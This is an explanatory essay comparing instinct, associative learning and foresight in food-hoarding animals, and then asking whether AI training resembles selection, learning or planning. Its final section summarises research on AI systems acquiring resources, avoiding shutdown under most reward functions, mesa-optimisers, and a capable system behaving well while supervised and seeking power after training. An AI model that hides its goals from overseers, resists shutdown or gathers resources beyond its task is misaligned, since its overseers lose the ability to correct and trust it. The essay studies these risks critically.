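Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The table compares them with the real ones.

| What the real animals did | What the simulated animals did |
|---|---|
| Ravens chose the bottle cap almost every time | Nearly the same |
| Ravens chose the stone in most trials | Chose it less often than the real birds |
| Ravens chose the cap less often when a treat was on the tray | Also did so, but the drop was smaller |
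| Ravens chose correctly every time when they could use the object at once | Nearly the same |
| Apes improved with the pipe, then did worse with the hook | Same pattern |
| Apes rarely brought back a hook they could not use (2 of 16 trials) | Brought it back more often |

The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, just as real ravens did better than real apes. Lind attributes this to the ravens' training. They had more practice and, unlike the apes, learned beforehand that the other objects were useless.

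As part of their case for planning, Kabadayi and Osvath argued that the ravens gave up the treat less often when the reward was further off because the birds took the delay into account. Lind's simulated ravens show the same pattern without doing so (third and fourth rows of the table). In his account, choosing the right object led straight to food every time in the last experiment, but only every second time in the others, because a bird that had to wait picked the object up once without any reward. However, the real drop with the bottle cap was larger than the simulated one, so something outside Lind's model may have added to it.

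The simulation was least accurate for the apes that had nothing to use the hook on. Lind notes that larger penalties for actions would bring it closer, but any model can be adjusted in this way after the result is known. He also questions how much we can learn from this experiment, since the apes had little chance to connect the hook with the food.

Lind had to guess some of the settings. Nobody had measured how much more the ravens liked the large reward than the small one, so he chose the values of 6 and 2, and he also chose the number of experiences with useless objects. He gave the simulated ravens no earlier learning, although real ravens raised by people have handled many objects. This may be why the simulated ravens did worse with the stone.

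Lind accepts that the model, which does not include hunger, cannot yet explain why jays store food contrary to their present appetite. It would also have trouble with the New Caledonian crows, which chose between tools that had all brought food before, according to which apparatus they had seen five minutes earlier. The model uses only what is in front of the animal, so it cannot explain that choice. Adding a memory of the last apparatus would solve this problem but make the model more complex.

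### When a simpler explanation is enough

Both simulations show that a learner without foresight could have produced most of these results, but they do not establish that jays and ravens learn this way. Lind concludes only that associative learning, the linking of events and actions that occur together, cannot be ruled out as a complete explanation.

If the results are equally probable under learning and under foresight, they don't favour either explanation. Someone who thought, before seeing the simulations, that jays probably plan can still think so, but can no longer cite these results as evidence. Support for foresight now has to come from results that the learning models cannot match.

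Advocates of learning also argue that we should prefer the simpler explanation. Lind argues that formal learning models are easier to reject than verbal accounts of higher mental abilities, which nobody can run on a computer. That is a fair complaint about much of the literature, but the Planning-By-Replay Model is a planning hypothesis that can be run. It treats hunger and memory the same way as its rival and differs in one part, so it is hard to call either much simpler.

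A better reason to prefer the Plastic Caching Model is that Brea and colleagues can explain how a brain would implement it. The model's weights change by rules that neuroscientists have found in several brain areas. Brea and colleagues have no detailed account of what a replaying jay's brain would store about each episode, how the sight of a peanut would call up the few relevant memories out of thousands, or how the bird would combine several replayed episodes into one decision. But this difference may reflect what neuroscientists have worked out so far rather than what a jay can do.

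Lind also draws on artificial intelligence, finding it odd that researchers credit associative learning with mastering video games, chess and Go, yet dismiss it as too weak to explain how ravens behave. The comparison with video games is reasonable. But the chess and Go programs also searched through possible future moves before choosing one, so they are poor examples of what learning can do without looking ahead.

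### What the defenders of foresight say

Osvath and Kabadayi answered their critics in 2018, before Lind's simulations appeared. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently perceive, in activities for which it has no inherited predisposition. Lind accepts the definition and points out that his simulated ravens satisfy it, since they pick up a stone now because of food that will come later, and nothing in the model predisposes them to use stones.

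One option is to accept that planning by this definition is real but undemanding, and that a trained dog does it. The other is to require that the animal represent the future situation, which Lind's simulated ravens do not. The value they assign to a stone reflects how good the future is likely to be, but not where the box will be or when it will return. This stricter definition is closer to what most people mean by foresight, but the real ravens' choices are not enough to prove that they meet it.

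Clayton's group has argued against associative explanations of how jays recover their food. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (2025), which she wrote with Ella Worsfold and Lucy Cheke, cites the experiments in which associations between trays and food would have sent jays to the wrong place. Clayton also co-wrote the paper on the Plastic Caching Model, which is compatible with that argument. The model's simulated jay passes those tests because it remembers what it hid, where and when, but it does not use that memory to look ahead.

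The two papers that Clayton co-wrote are harder to reconcile on planning. A year after the simulations, Davies and Clayton called the experiments with specific satiety "clear evidence against" the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, though they also mentioned "abundant disagreements" about how to interpret such work. Yet a simulated Plastic Caching jay would store food that it does not want now but will want later, with no idea of that later appetite. If the hypothesis is only about behaviour, both the real jays and the simulated ones would contradict it. But if it is about acting for a need the animal foresees, the experiments cannot refute it, because a bird without foresight could pass them.

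Inheritance still matters in both simulations. Brea and Gerstner note that a general-purpose learner with a more flexible memory would eventually learn to cache, but would probably need many more rounds of hiding and recovering food, whereas young birds start caching at about six weeks. The simulated jay learns quickly because its programmers gave it an urge to hide things, separate hungers for different foods, a memory organised by age and a rule about places where it goes hungry. In a real jay, natural selection would have had to produce all of these.

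### An experiment to separate the two models

Brea and colleagues propose a new experiment for which the Plastic Caching Model and the Planning-By-Replay Model make different predictions, and they expect a moderate number of birds to be enough to tell the models apart. They recommend simulating any new design first to find out how many birds it needs. They also ask experimenters to record when each bird takes each action, because they had only averages and could not fit their models to what individual birds did.

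A hypothetical experiment shows how the two models can make different predictions. A jay hides worms in a red tray every other day. Some hours earlier, it sees either a green tray or a blue one. The worms in the red tray always disappear after a green tray and are always safe after a blue one. In the Plastic Caching model, the red tray has a single caching weight for worms, which goes up after blue days and down after green ones, so the jay hides about the same number of worms there whichever colour it saw earlier. A jay that replays memories matches its recent experience to similar past occasions. After seeing green, it recalls earlier green days, replays what followed up to the loss of the worms, and hides fewer.

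If real jays behaved like the replaying bird, the current Plastic Caching Model would be wrong, and Brea and Gerstner wrote in 2019 that new experiments might falsify it. But a slightly more complex learning model could also produce this behaviour. If its caching weights also depended on which tray the jay had seen that morning, the green tray would become a signal not to use the red one. The jay could learn this from results, without replaying or expecting anything.

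## How can one tell which process built a hoard?

A learner with a good enough memory can do most of what a planner does, so a single clever choice rarely shows how the animal made it. Experimenters learn more by removing something one process depends on and watching whether the animal still hoards. An inherited rule depends on the present situation resembling the ones in which the rule evolved. Model-free learning depends on the results of earlier actions. Foresight depends on some knowledge of what is coming, which an animal may have learned without ever storing anything.

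### Removing the experience

The squirrels that Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised on liquid food went through the motions of burying their first nuts, which they could not have learned from experience with nuts. If they had ignored the nuts, we would have learned less, because an inherited behaviour may appear only at a certain age or season. This kind of test also applies only to the first hoard. By its second autumn, a squirrel with an inherited urge to bury nuts may have learned which places to avoid, or begun to expect the winter.

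An animal's first hoard is a poor test of foresight. An animal that has never gone short of food has nothing from which to predict a shortage, so even a squirrel that was very good at planning would fail the test.

The breakfast test on scrub-jays removed only the results of storing and left the birds their knowledge of the two rooms. The birds also had no warning that they would get whole nuts that evening, which provides the surprise that Zentall asks for in tests of memory.

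A single surprise trial rules out a trained habit of storing, but not an inherited one, because compensatory caching would work even on a jay's first evening.

### Making the stored good worthless

Outcome devaluation is psychologists' standard test of whether an animal acts because it expects a particular result. Researchers make the result lose its value while the animal is doing something else, then give the animal another chance to act.

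In 1981 Adams and Anthony Dickinson, who later worked on the scrub-jay experiments, trained rats to press a lever for either sugar pellets or mixed food pellets. The rats got the other kind free when they were not pressing. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats an aversion to one of the two foods. The usual method, which *Investigating habits* describes, is to pair the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it produced no pellets. The rats pressed least if the lever had earlier produced the food they now disliked.

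Pressing the lever produced nothing during this last test, so the rats could not have learned then that it led to something nasty. A general dislike of the experiment does not explain the result either, because the rats with an aversion to the free food had gone through the same treatment and pressed more. The rats with an aversion to sugar must have combined two facts they had learned at different times, that the lever brought sugar and that sugar was now bad.

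Some invented numbers show why a model-free learner fails this test. Suppose that nine presses in ten bring a pellet and that a pellet is worth 6. A rat with a model can work out what a press is worth whenever it needs to:

before the aversion: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

after the aversion: 0.9 × 0 = 0

A model-free rat has only the tendency to press that it learned in training, with a strength of about 5.4, and no record of what produced that value. It will therefore start the test pressing as hard as before.

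Real rats sometimes behave like this after long training, and psychologists then describe the pressing as a habit. Researchers dispute how often this happens. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an experimenter can also mistake a purposeful action for a habit by devaluing the reward too weakly. A rat that still likes sugar somewhat has a reason to keep pressing. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice drink one flavour of a nutritional drink for 45 minutes before each test, and checked that they drank as much of the flavour they had worked for as of the other. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling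 up on the flavour they had worked for.

*Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) adds that failing the test does not by itself prove a habit. One must also show that a particular signal triggers a particular response. A pass is easier to interpret, because the animal must know something about what its action leads to.

Scrub-jays passed a version of this test when they were full of dog biscuit and searched for peanuts instead, but that tested searching for food, not storing it. The jays that almost stopped storing worms in the 2005 experiment had already dug up foul worms from their own caches, which could have weakened their habit of storing them. To test storing, an experimenter could let a jay discover that buried worms go bad without letting it recover any of its own, perhaps by using a dish that someone else had stocked. The jay would then get fresh worms and an empty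 tray. If it ate the worms but hid none at this first opportunity, a weakened habit of hiding worms could not be the reason.

### Changing the good, the place or the need

The red-cheeked squirrels in China that cut the embryos out of acorns had probably never met those acorns before, but their distant ancestors may well have. A test that separates an inherited rule from the alternatives therefore needs an item or a place that is new to the species, not only to the individual. Suppose a squirrel learns in October that a plastic key opens a box of nuts, and that the box will be in the garden only in January. No squirrel can have inherited a rule for keys. But a squirrel that has often used the key to get nuts might hide it because the key itself has become attractive, as a bottle cap may have become for ravens. The test would be better if the squirrel had learned what the key does by watching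 another animal use it. Even then, *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* indicates that an object may gain value for an animal that only sees someone else rewarded for it.

Natural selection can prepare an animal for any need that arose in every generation, even one the animal does not feel yet. Tests that involve a future need, such as the experiments on jays and specific satiety, therefore cannot separate foresight from selection unless the experimenter invents a pattern of needs that the animal's ancestors did not face.

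Work on rats suggests another complication. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) argue in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* that hunger and thirst affect goal-directed actions through two processes, one of which works through signals the animal associates with the reward. A rat in a place where it has often been fed may therefore keep working for reasons that have little to do with how much it expects the food to be worth. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then made them less hungry. When pressing no longer produced pellets, the rats pressed as much as before, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Apparently a rat has to eat the pellets when it is not hungry to learn that they are worth less to it then.

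If jays are similar, a jay might correctly foresee that it will be full of kibble tomorrow but not know how little it will want kibble then. This could cause it to fail the first trial.

The table shows what an animal should do in each test if only one process were at work.

| Test | Inherited rule | Model-free learning | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the animal with nothing to hoard, then give it food to store | Stores at once, in the usual way for its species | Stores only once storing has paid | Stores only if it has some other reason to expect a shortage |
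| Make the stored good worthless, without letting the animal recover any of its own | Keeps storing | Keeps storing until its own stores disappoint it | Stops at once |
| Offer a good or place that its ancestors never met | Ignores it, or treats it like something familiar that it resembles | Stores it after it has brought a reward | Stores it as soon as it knows the use |
| Arrange a need that it will feel only later | Provides for it if the need came up in every generation | Provides for it after earlier recoveries | Provides for it the first time, if it knows what is coming |
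| Give it one chance to store, with no earlier reward for storing | Chooses correctly only if the situation fits the rule | Has no preference | Chooses correctly |

Each test in the table, taken alone, leaves room for at least one other explanation. A squirrel that foresees winter would behave the same in the fourth test as one that merely inherits the urge to hoard, and a jay could pass the fifth because of an inherited preference for bare places. Foresight would be hard to deny in an animal that passed several tests at once by storing an unfamiliar object at its first opportunity, for a need it did not yet feel, and stopping as soon as it learned elsewhere that the object had become useless.

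### When is it worth learning?

The theory of how learning evolves gives some idea of which process to expect. *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises an influential 1991 contribution to it by the behavioural ecologist David Stephens. In surroundings that never change, an animal born with the right response gains nothing from learning, which has drawbacks. If the past gives no information about the future, there is nothing to learn. Learning is worthwhile when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one animal's life.

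Suppose a jay stores food for 100 nights and must choose each night between a low place and a high one, only one of which is safe. A jay that learns uses both places equally for the first 10 nights and is right half the time. After that its experience leads it to the safe place on 90 per cent of nights:

5 + 0.9 × 90 = 86 safe nights

Another jay inherits a preference for high places. If these have been safe on 95 per cent of nights over many generations, it averages 95 safe nights in 100 and does better than the learner, but if they have been safe on only 60 per cent, it does worse. When thieves move at random from night to night, the learner has 50 safe nights in 100, no more than if it always used the same place, and it still uses resources to maintain its ability to learn.

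Emilie Snell-Rood and colleagues found that better learners among cabbage white butterflies have fewer eggs. Forming long-term memories also shortens the lives of fruit flies.

Because fruit flies breed quickly, researchers can watch selection favour learning. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on either of two jellies, one of which had earlier tasted bitter. They raised the next generation from eggs laid on the other jelly, so flies that remembered which one had been bitter left more young. The flies evolved to learn faster and remember better.

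Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, varied the two quantities in the jay example, how reliable a fly's experience was and how constant the best choice was. After 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning or unlearned behaviour had evolved. In a further experiment, which lasted 40 generations, either smell or colour was the reliable guide, and flies learned better about whichever had been reliable for their population. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, call such ready-made aptitudes "prepared learning". The jays that were storing fewer worms than peanuts after only two bad recoveries may have had such an aptitude, and so may rats, which can learn to avoid a taste even when the illness follows hours later.

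Learned and inherited behaviour are not simple alternatives, as Mery and Kawecki (2004) argue in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*. In the learning model described in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, genes set how readily an animal tries each action and forms each association. An animal with loose genetic constraints can learn almost anything, while one with the strictest constraints may have only one behaviour available, which an observer would call an instinct.

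The theory fits hoarding quite well. Winter returns in every generation, which favours an inherited urge to store food, whereas thieves such as rats move around during a jay's life, which favours learning. The number of problems a hoarder faces may also matter. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2016) uses a model to show that learning can evolve under a wider range of conditions when an animal meets more distinct challenges during its life. But this only makes the explanation plausible. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out that comparisons between living species rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. For example, nobody knows how often thieves moved around in the woods where jays evolved.

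### When is it worth planning?

Planning takes more energy and effort than learning by results. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* mentions the energy a larger brain needs, and suggests that most animals manage well enough with innate rules or associative learning. The extra accuracy of planning does not always bring better results. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that it does not in the best-known laboratory task for telling planning (model-based choice) from learning by results (model-free choice), or in several variants of that task.

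The jay with the stump and the wall shows when planning would help. Under the learning rule described earlier, it needs about eight mornings of loss to abandon a place after the rat moves, while a jay that saw the rat and planned could switch the same evening. Suppose a night's food is worth 10 units and a brain that can plan uses an extra 100 units over the season. Planning saves about 80 units if the rat moves once, which is less than the brain uses, and 400 or more if the rat moves five times. But it saves nothing if the jay never sees the rat, because the jay has to know about the change before it loses food.

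Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, compared planning with habit in simulated prey that had to reach safety while a predator hunted them. Some prey planned by imagining up to 5,000 future states at each move, which let them look about six moves ahead. Others repeated whole routes that had worked before. In open spaces and in very cluttered ones, the same few routes kept working, and habit did as well as planning. In patchy surroundings, like a savanna, the best route depended on what the predator did, and habit did much worse. The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate idea of how the predator behaved, which a real animal would not automatically have.

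Winter is more like the open space. It does not respond to what a squirrel does, so an old routine keeps working. Other animals that watch and steal are more like the predator, and protecting stores from them seems a likelier use for foresight than filling the stores in autumn. The evidence for foresight in protecting stores is weak too, since some of the findings in Eurasian jays did not replicate.

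### Tendencies without the purpose behind them

Natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, but it does not give animals the goal of reproducing. In the early 1990s the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out inherited adaptations rather than trying to maximise their reproductive success. An animal that did have that goal would abandon any tendency as soon as the tendency stopped aiding reproduction.

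One can apply the logic of outcome devaluation, which tests whether a behavior persists after its outcome loses value. A pet hamster with a full bowl and no mate gains no reproductive benefit from carrying seeds to a corner of its cage, but does so anyway. Jays hide stones, and the golden hamsters that kept losing their hoards did not eat more at each meal, although they were losing weight. Hoarding continues without the benefit for which it evolved, so it is a clear case of carrying out an evolved tendency.

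Even if a jay pictured tomorrow's breakfast and chose its hiding place accordingly, it would be planning to eat rather than to leave descendants. Natural selection made jays want food because those that ate left more young.

### Do animals save anything like money?

The urge to hoard is tied to particular goods, mostly food. An inherited tendency would be a poor explanation if an animal stockpiled something that its ancestors never met and that it could use for many purposes. Satin bowerbirds collect bottle tops and other blue plastic, but they seem to treat these like the blue feathers and flowers they resemble, using them all to decorate the structures where they court females.

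In 1936 John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for poker chips that they could exchange for food at a machine. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite this and later work as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it buys. In 2001 Cláudia Sousa and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described chimpanzees that earned tokens by matching pictures or symbols on a touch screen and exchanged them at a vending machine. Without being taught to save, they began to collect several tokens before going to the machine. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had accompanied his mother, Ai, to the sessions, started to go through the whole sequence by himself at two years and three months.

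Foresight is not needed to explain the saving. Conditioned reinforcement can make a token pleasant to get, and a chimpanzee that enjoys getting tokens may simply go on earning them. Learning could also favour larger collections. Suppose that a token buys food worth 3 and that each visit to the machine costs effort worth 2. Exchanging one token per visit gives a gain of 1 per token. With five tokens, the gain is

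(5 × 3 − 2) / 5 = 2.6 per token

A chimpanzee that sometimes happened to bring several tokens would do better on those visits, so its tendency to bring only one would weaken by comparison.

Tokens are also unlikely to be goods of general use to these animals. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, five capuchins learned to hand over green chips, black tubes and brass hooks, but each kind of token could be exchanged for only one kind of food. In other experiments, however, capuchins have exchanged tokens for tools as well as food. Some animals may care more about the exchange than about the object. According to *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, birds that had learned to trade tokens sometimes pushed other objects through the wire when no tokens were available, although this had never brought them food.

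Long-tailed macaques also trade outside the laboratory. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* describes free-ranging monkeys that rob people of objects and exchange them for food. This bartering does not require them to build up a stock. The macaque study of learning from human models cites experiments in which monkeys failed to plan their use of tokens so as to get more food later.

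An experiment could test whether a chimpanzee saves with the future in mind. The chimpanzee would earn tokens at a touch screen and exchange them for food at a machine. On some days the screen would shut at noon while the machine stayed open, and a signal in the morning would show which kind of day it was. The chimpanzee would first learn what the signal meant on days when it could not earn tokens. If it then collected extra tokens the first time it saw the early-closing signal and could earn them, even though it was not hungry, earlier rewards for saving could not explain the choice. If it stopped working as soon as it saw that the machine was empty, it would also pass the devaluation test.

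## Does training an AI system resemble selection, learning or foresight?

An AI system could gather money, computing time or access to other computers, which are useful for almost any purpose, unlike the food that animals hoard. It could do this without being instructed to, because engineers train a modern AI system and see what it does instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Selection, learning and foresight could each describe the training or the behaviour of the finished system, and the best description of the training may not fit the behaviour.

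### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a long series of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output. A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine the output. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first.

Engineers usually improve the weights by gradient descent. A training program measures the error in the output, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and moves every weight slightly in the better direction. Take a network with a single weight, whose output is the weight times the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which means that a higher weight would reduce it. If the program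 moves the weight by a twentieth of the slope,

new weight = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, which gives the right answer.

Developers first train a language model, a network that produces text, in this way to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training program makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The network itself is the policy, since it turns each situation into an action. The simulated jay's caching weights are a very small policy of the same kind.

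Suppose a software agent can either gather spare computing time before a task or start at once. Each action has a score of 0, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. One simple learning rule raises the score of the action the agent took by

rate × reward × (1 − probability of that action)

and lowers the other score by the same amount. If the rate and the reward are both 1, the probability of gathering rises to about 73 per cent after one reward and 82 per cent after two. If gathering then stops paying and the reward falls to 0, this rule changes nothing and the agent goes on gathering. Developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that a disappointing result does weaken an action.

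Gradient descent adjusts a network in response to errors and rewards that have already occurred. It does not represent a future in which the agent will need computing time, and in this respect it resembles natural selection and model-free learning. However, the network it produces may compare possible futures when it acts.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does not search for anything. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system searches in this way.

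### Two routes to a hoard

A trained system might gather resources because it foresees a use for them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) called the general idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. Matter, energy and computing power, for example, can be useful for nearly any project, given good enough technology.

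Bostrom applies this even to an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it can get resources without effort and has nothing better to do. He also notes that gathering more may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get or use resources, or whose rivals have already taken what was available.

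A system might also gather resources out of habit. If reward often followed gathering, training strengthened the behavior, and the system may continue without representing any use for what it gathers. The golden hamsters behaved similarly when they kept carrying food home while an experimenter removed it, although their habit was probably largely inherited.

Omohundro uses the word "drives" for the tendencies he expects in AI systems. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests something like a psychological urge. He points out that most people fill out their tax returns because they can see what would happen otherwise, not because they have a drive to do so. His argument is about AI systems that gather resources because they foresee the consequences in this way. A trained habit of gathering would be more like an urge.

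The two routes lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Gathering by foresight | Gathering by trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| A useful resource that never appeared in training | Gathers it once it knows the use | Ignores it, unless it resembles something rewarded in training |
| The task is about to end and nothing will carry over | Stops | Continues |
| Training never rewarded gathering, but it would now help | Gathers | Does not gather |
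| Gathering has become costly | Weighs the cost against the use | Continues until further training weakens the habit |

A system that plans might also hide its hoarding. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with unwanted goals would behave as people prefer while it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. It would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour, and after training it might seek power more openly. This is an argument about future systems, not a finding, but if it is right, such a system would gather little during tests, and an absence of hoarding there would not rule out foresight.

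### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the instrumental-convergence argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents that move between a limited number of states and collect a reward in each, set by a reward function. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

A simplified version of their example has a robot in a hall.

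| Where the robot is | Where it can go next |
|---|---|
| Hall | Off, left room or corridor |
| Corridor | Room A or room B |
| Left room, room A or room B | Stays there |
| Off | Stays off |

The robot's goal is to maximize its average reward over a very long time, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose the four possible places, which are off, the left room, room A and room B, are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Each place is the best one in six of the 24 possible orders. The robot should therefore avoid being switched off in 18 of them, and should take the corridor to room A or B twice as often as it should go left.

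The proof depends on swapping rewards. In any order where being off is best, swapping the reward for off with the reward for room A makes room A best. The same swap works with room B and with the left room, so every order that favours off has three partners that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of final states contains a copy of another, an optimal policy will end up in the larger set for most arrangements of the rewards. Switching off is usually a single state with no way out, while a running agent can reach many others.

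They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average. From the corridor the robot can choose the better of two rooms, worth 0.67 on average, and from the hall it can choose the best of four places, worth 0.8.

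An optimal agent does not always choose the state with the most power. In another of their examples, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second path is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. The more powerful state gives access to an extra option, but going through that state is a detour for an agent that wants one of the other options.

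Turner and colleagues also apply the result to Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement and vary the rewards. Few of these reward functions resemble the game's own score, but for most of them it is still best not to die immediately, because a live player can reach thousands of situations while a dead one is stuck on the final screen.

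The theorem describes which behaviour is optimal, not how an agent produces it. The robot's optimal policy could be a list with the entry "in the hall, take the corridor", and the robot could follow it without knowing that the corridor leads to rooms. Similarly, proof that caching helps jays survive does not show whether they do it by instinct, learning or planning.

### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

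Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents usually see only part of their situation. They also count every arrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. They argue that designers may still find it hard to choose rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, but acknowledge that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

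A similar result can hold for agents that are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that a decision-maker only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards other outcomes. A robot that often makes mistakes but usually heads for whichever place its settings favour would still avoid being switched off under most settings.

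Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider which goals are consistent with an agent's training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

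Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a situation unlike any in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has not fixed how much the agent values the new states, so the swapping argument applies to them. In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but if it carries on it can collect a reward repeatedly. If it values each step 10 per cent less than the one before, staying in a state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times a single visit, so shutdown would have to be more than ten times as rewarding as a single visit to be the better choice. With three such states to stay in, the agent avoids shutdown under at least three quarters of the goals that fit its training.

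This result depends on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, which excludes a system that acts by habit. Training must also pick that goal at random from those consistent with its training. Gradient descent may instead favour certain goals, such as simple ones, and nobody has shown whether these would make shutdown more or less attractive than randomly chosen goals would.

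Philosophers have questioned the general claim too. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reports that Gallow, who used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, accepts that some goals are convergent but does not think that power is one of them. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent, but shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether a boat or a lorry gives an agent more power depends on whether its business is at sea or on land. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because almost any goal then favours taking it. It is therefore a weak guide to whether an ordinary software agent will stockpile computing time.

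### Can training produce a planner?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can produce a system that plans even if nobody intends it to, because searching for a good action is sometimes the best way to score well. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because the training process that found it is also an optimiser.

They expect this to depend largely on how varied the tasks are. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training has no need to produce search there. With many different tasks, training has to spread its effort over all of them, while a system that can search puts its whole effort into the task it faces. In their simplified model, the total effort per task is

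(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the effort that training can supply, N is the number of tasks, x is the amount of searching the finished system does on each task, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build a system that searches that much. In an invented example, P is 1,000 and each unit of search takes 50 units of training effort to build, so x can be at most 20. With 10 tasks, a system with no search gets 100 per task and a system with the maximum gets 20. With 100 tasks, the system with no search gets 10 and the one with the maximum still gets 20. Search becomes the better choice once there are more than 50 tasks.

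The model does not cover how training would reach that result. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search procedure that helps only when most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues also expect that penalising computing time would favour ready-made habits, and that giving the system memory for intermediate results would favour search. In 2019 they thought that the AI systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but that this would be hard to check, partly because there was no precise definition of an optimiser.

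Developers also deliberately build planning into AI systems. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a person gives a goal in ordinary words, a language model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it as results come in. Such a system can plan even if the language model does no hidden search.

A planner's goal can come from training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to find the exit in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might head skilfully for any red object instead. Similarly, if gathering computing time had always helped during training, a system might acquire computing time as a goal in itself and plan cleverly to get it. It would pass a test of foresight but keep gathering computing time when the task no longer needed it. It would count as a mixture of the two routes in the table above.

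### Is training like evolution?

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their main comparison. Selection favoured organisms that left more descendants. Most organisms, such as plants, follow ready-made rules, but humans search for ways to reach their own goals, and some decide not to have children. A process that optimises for one thing can therefore produce a planner with a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an "evocative analogy" and partly as proof that this can happen, but they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. They point out that people evolved to like sugar because it gave them energy, and then invented sweeteners that give almost none.

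Critics object that gradient descent works much more like learning within a lifetime. Selection acts through the number of young a jay leaves, which also depends on hawks and weather, so it does not separately correct how the jay hid each of its 1,000 nuts. Gradient descent corrects every weight after each batch of examples. Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that evolution resembles an automatic search for a learning method, while AI developers mostly write the learning method themselves, so a training run is closer to one animal's education. In 2023, Quintin Pope objected on related grounds to the claim that AI abilities will suddenly outrun human control, as human abilities outran evolution. He argued that humans advanced so fast because evolution had slowly built brains that learned far faster than it did, and that AI training has no such gap because developers adjust the weights directly.

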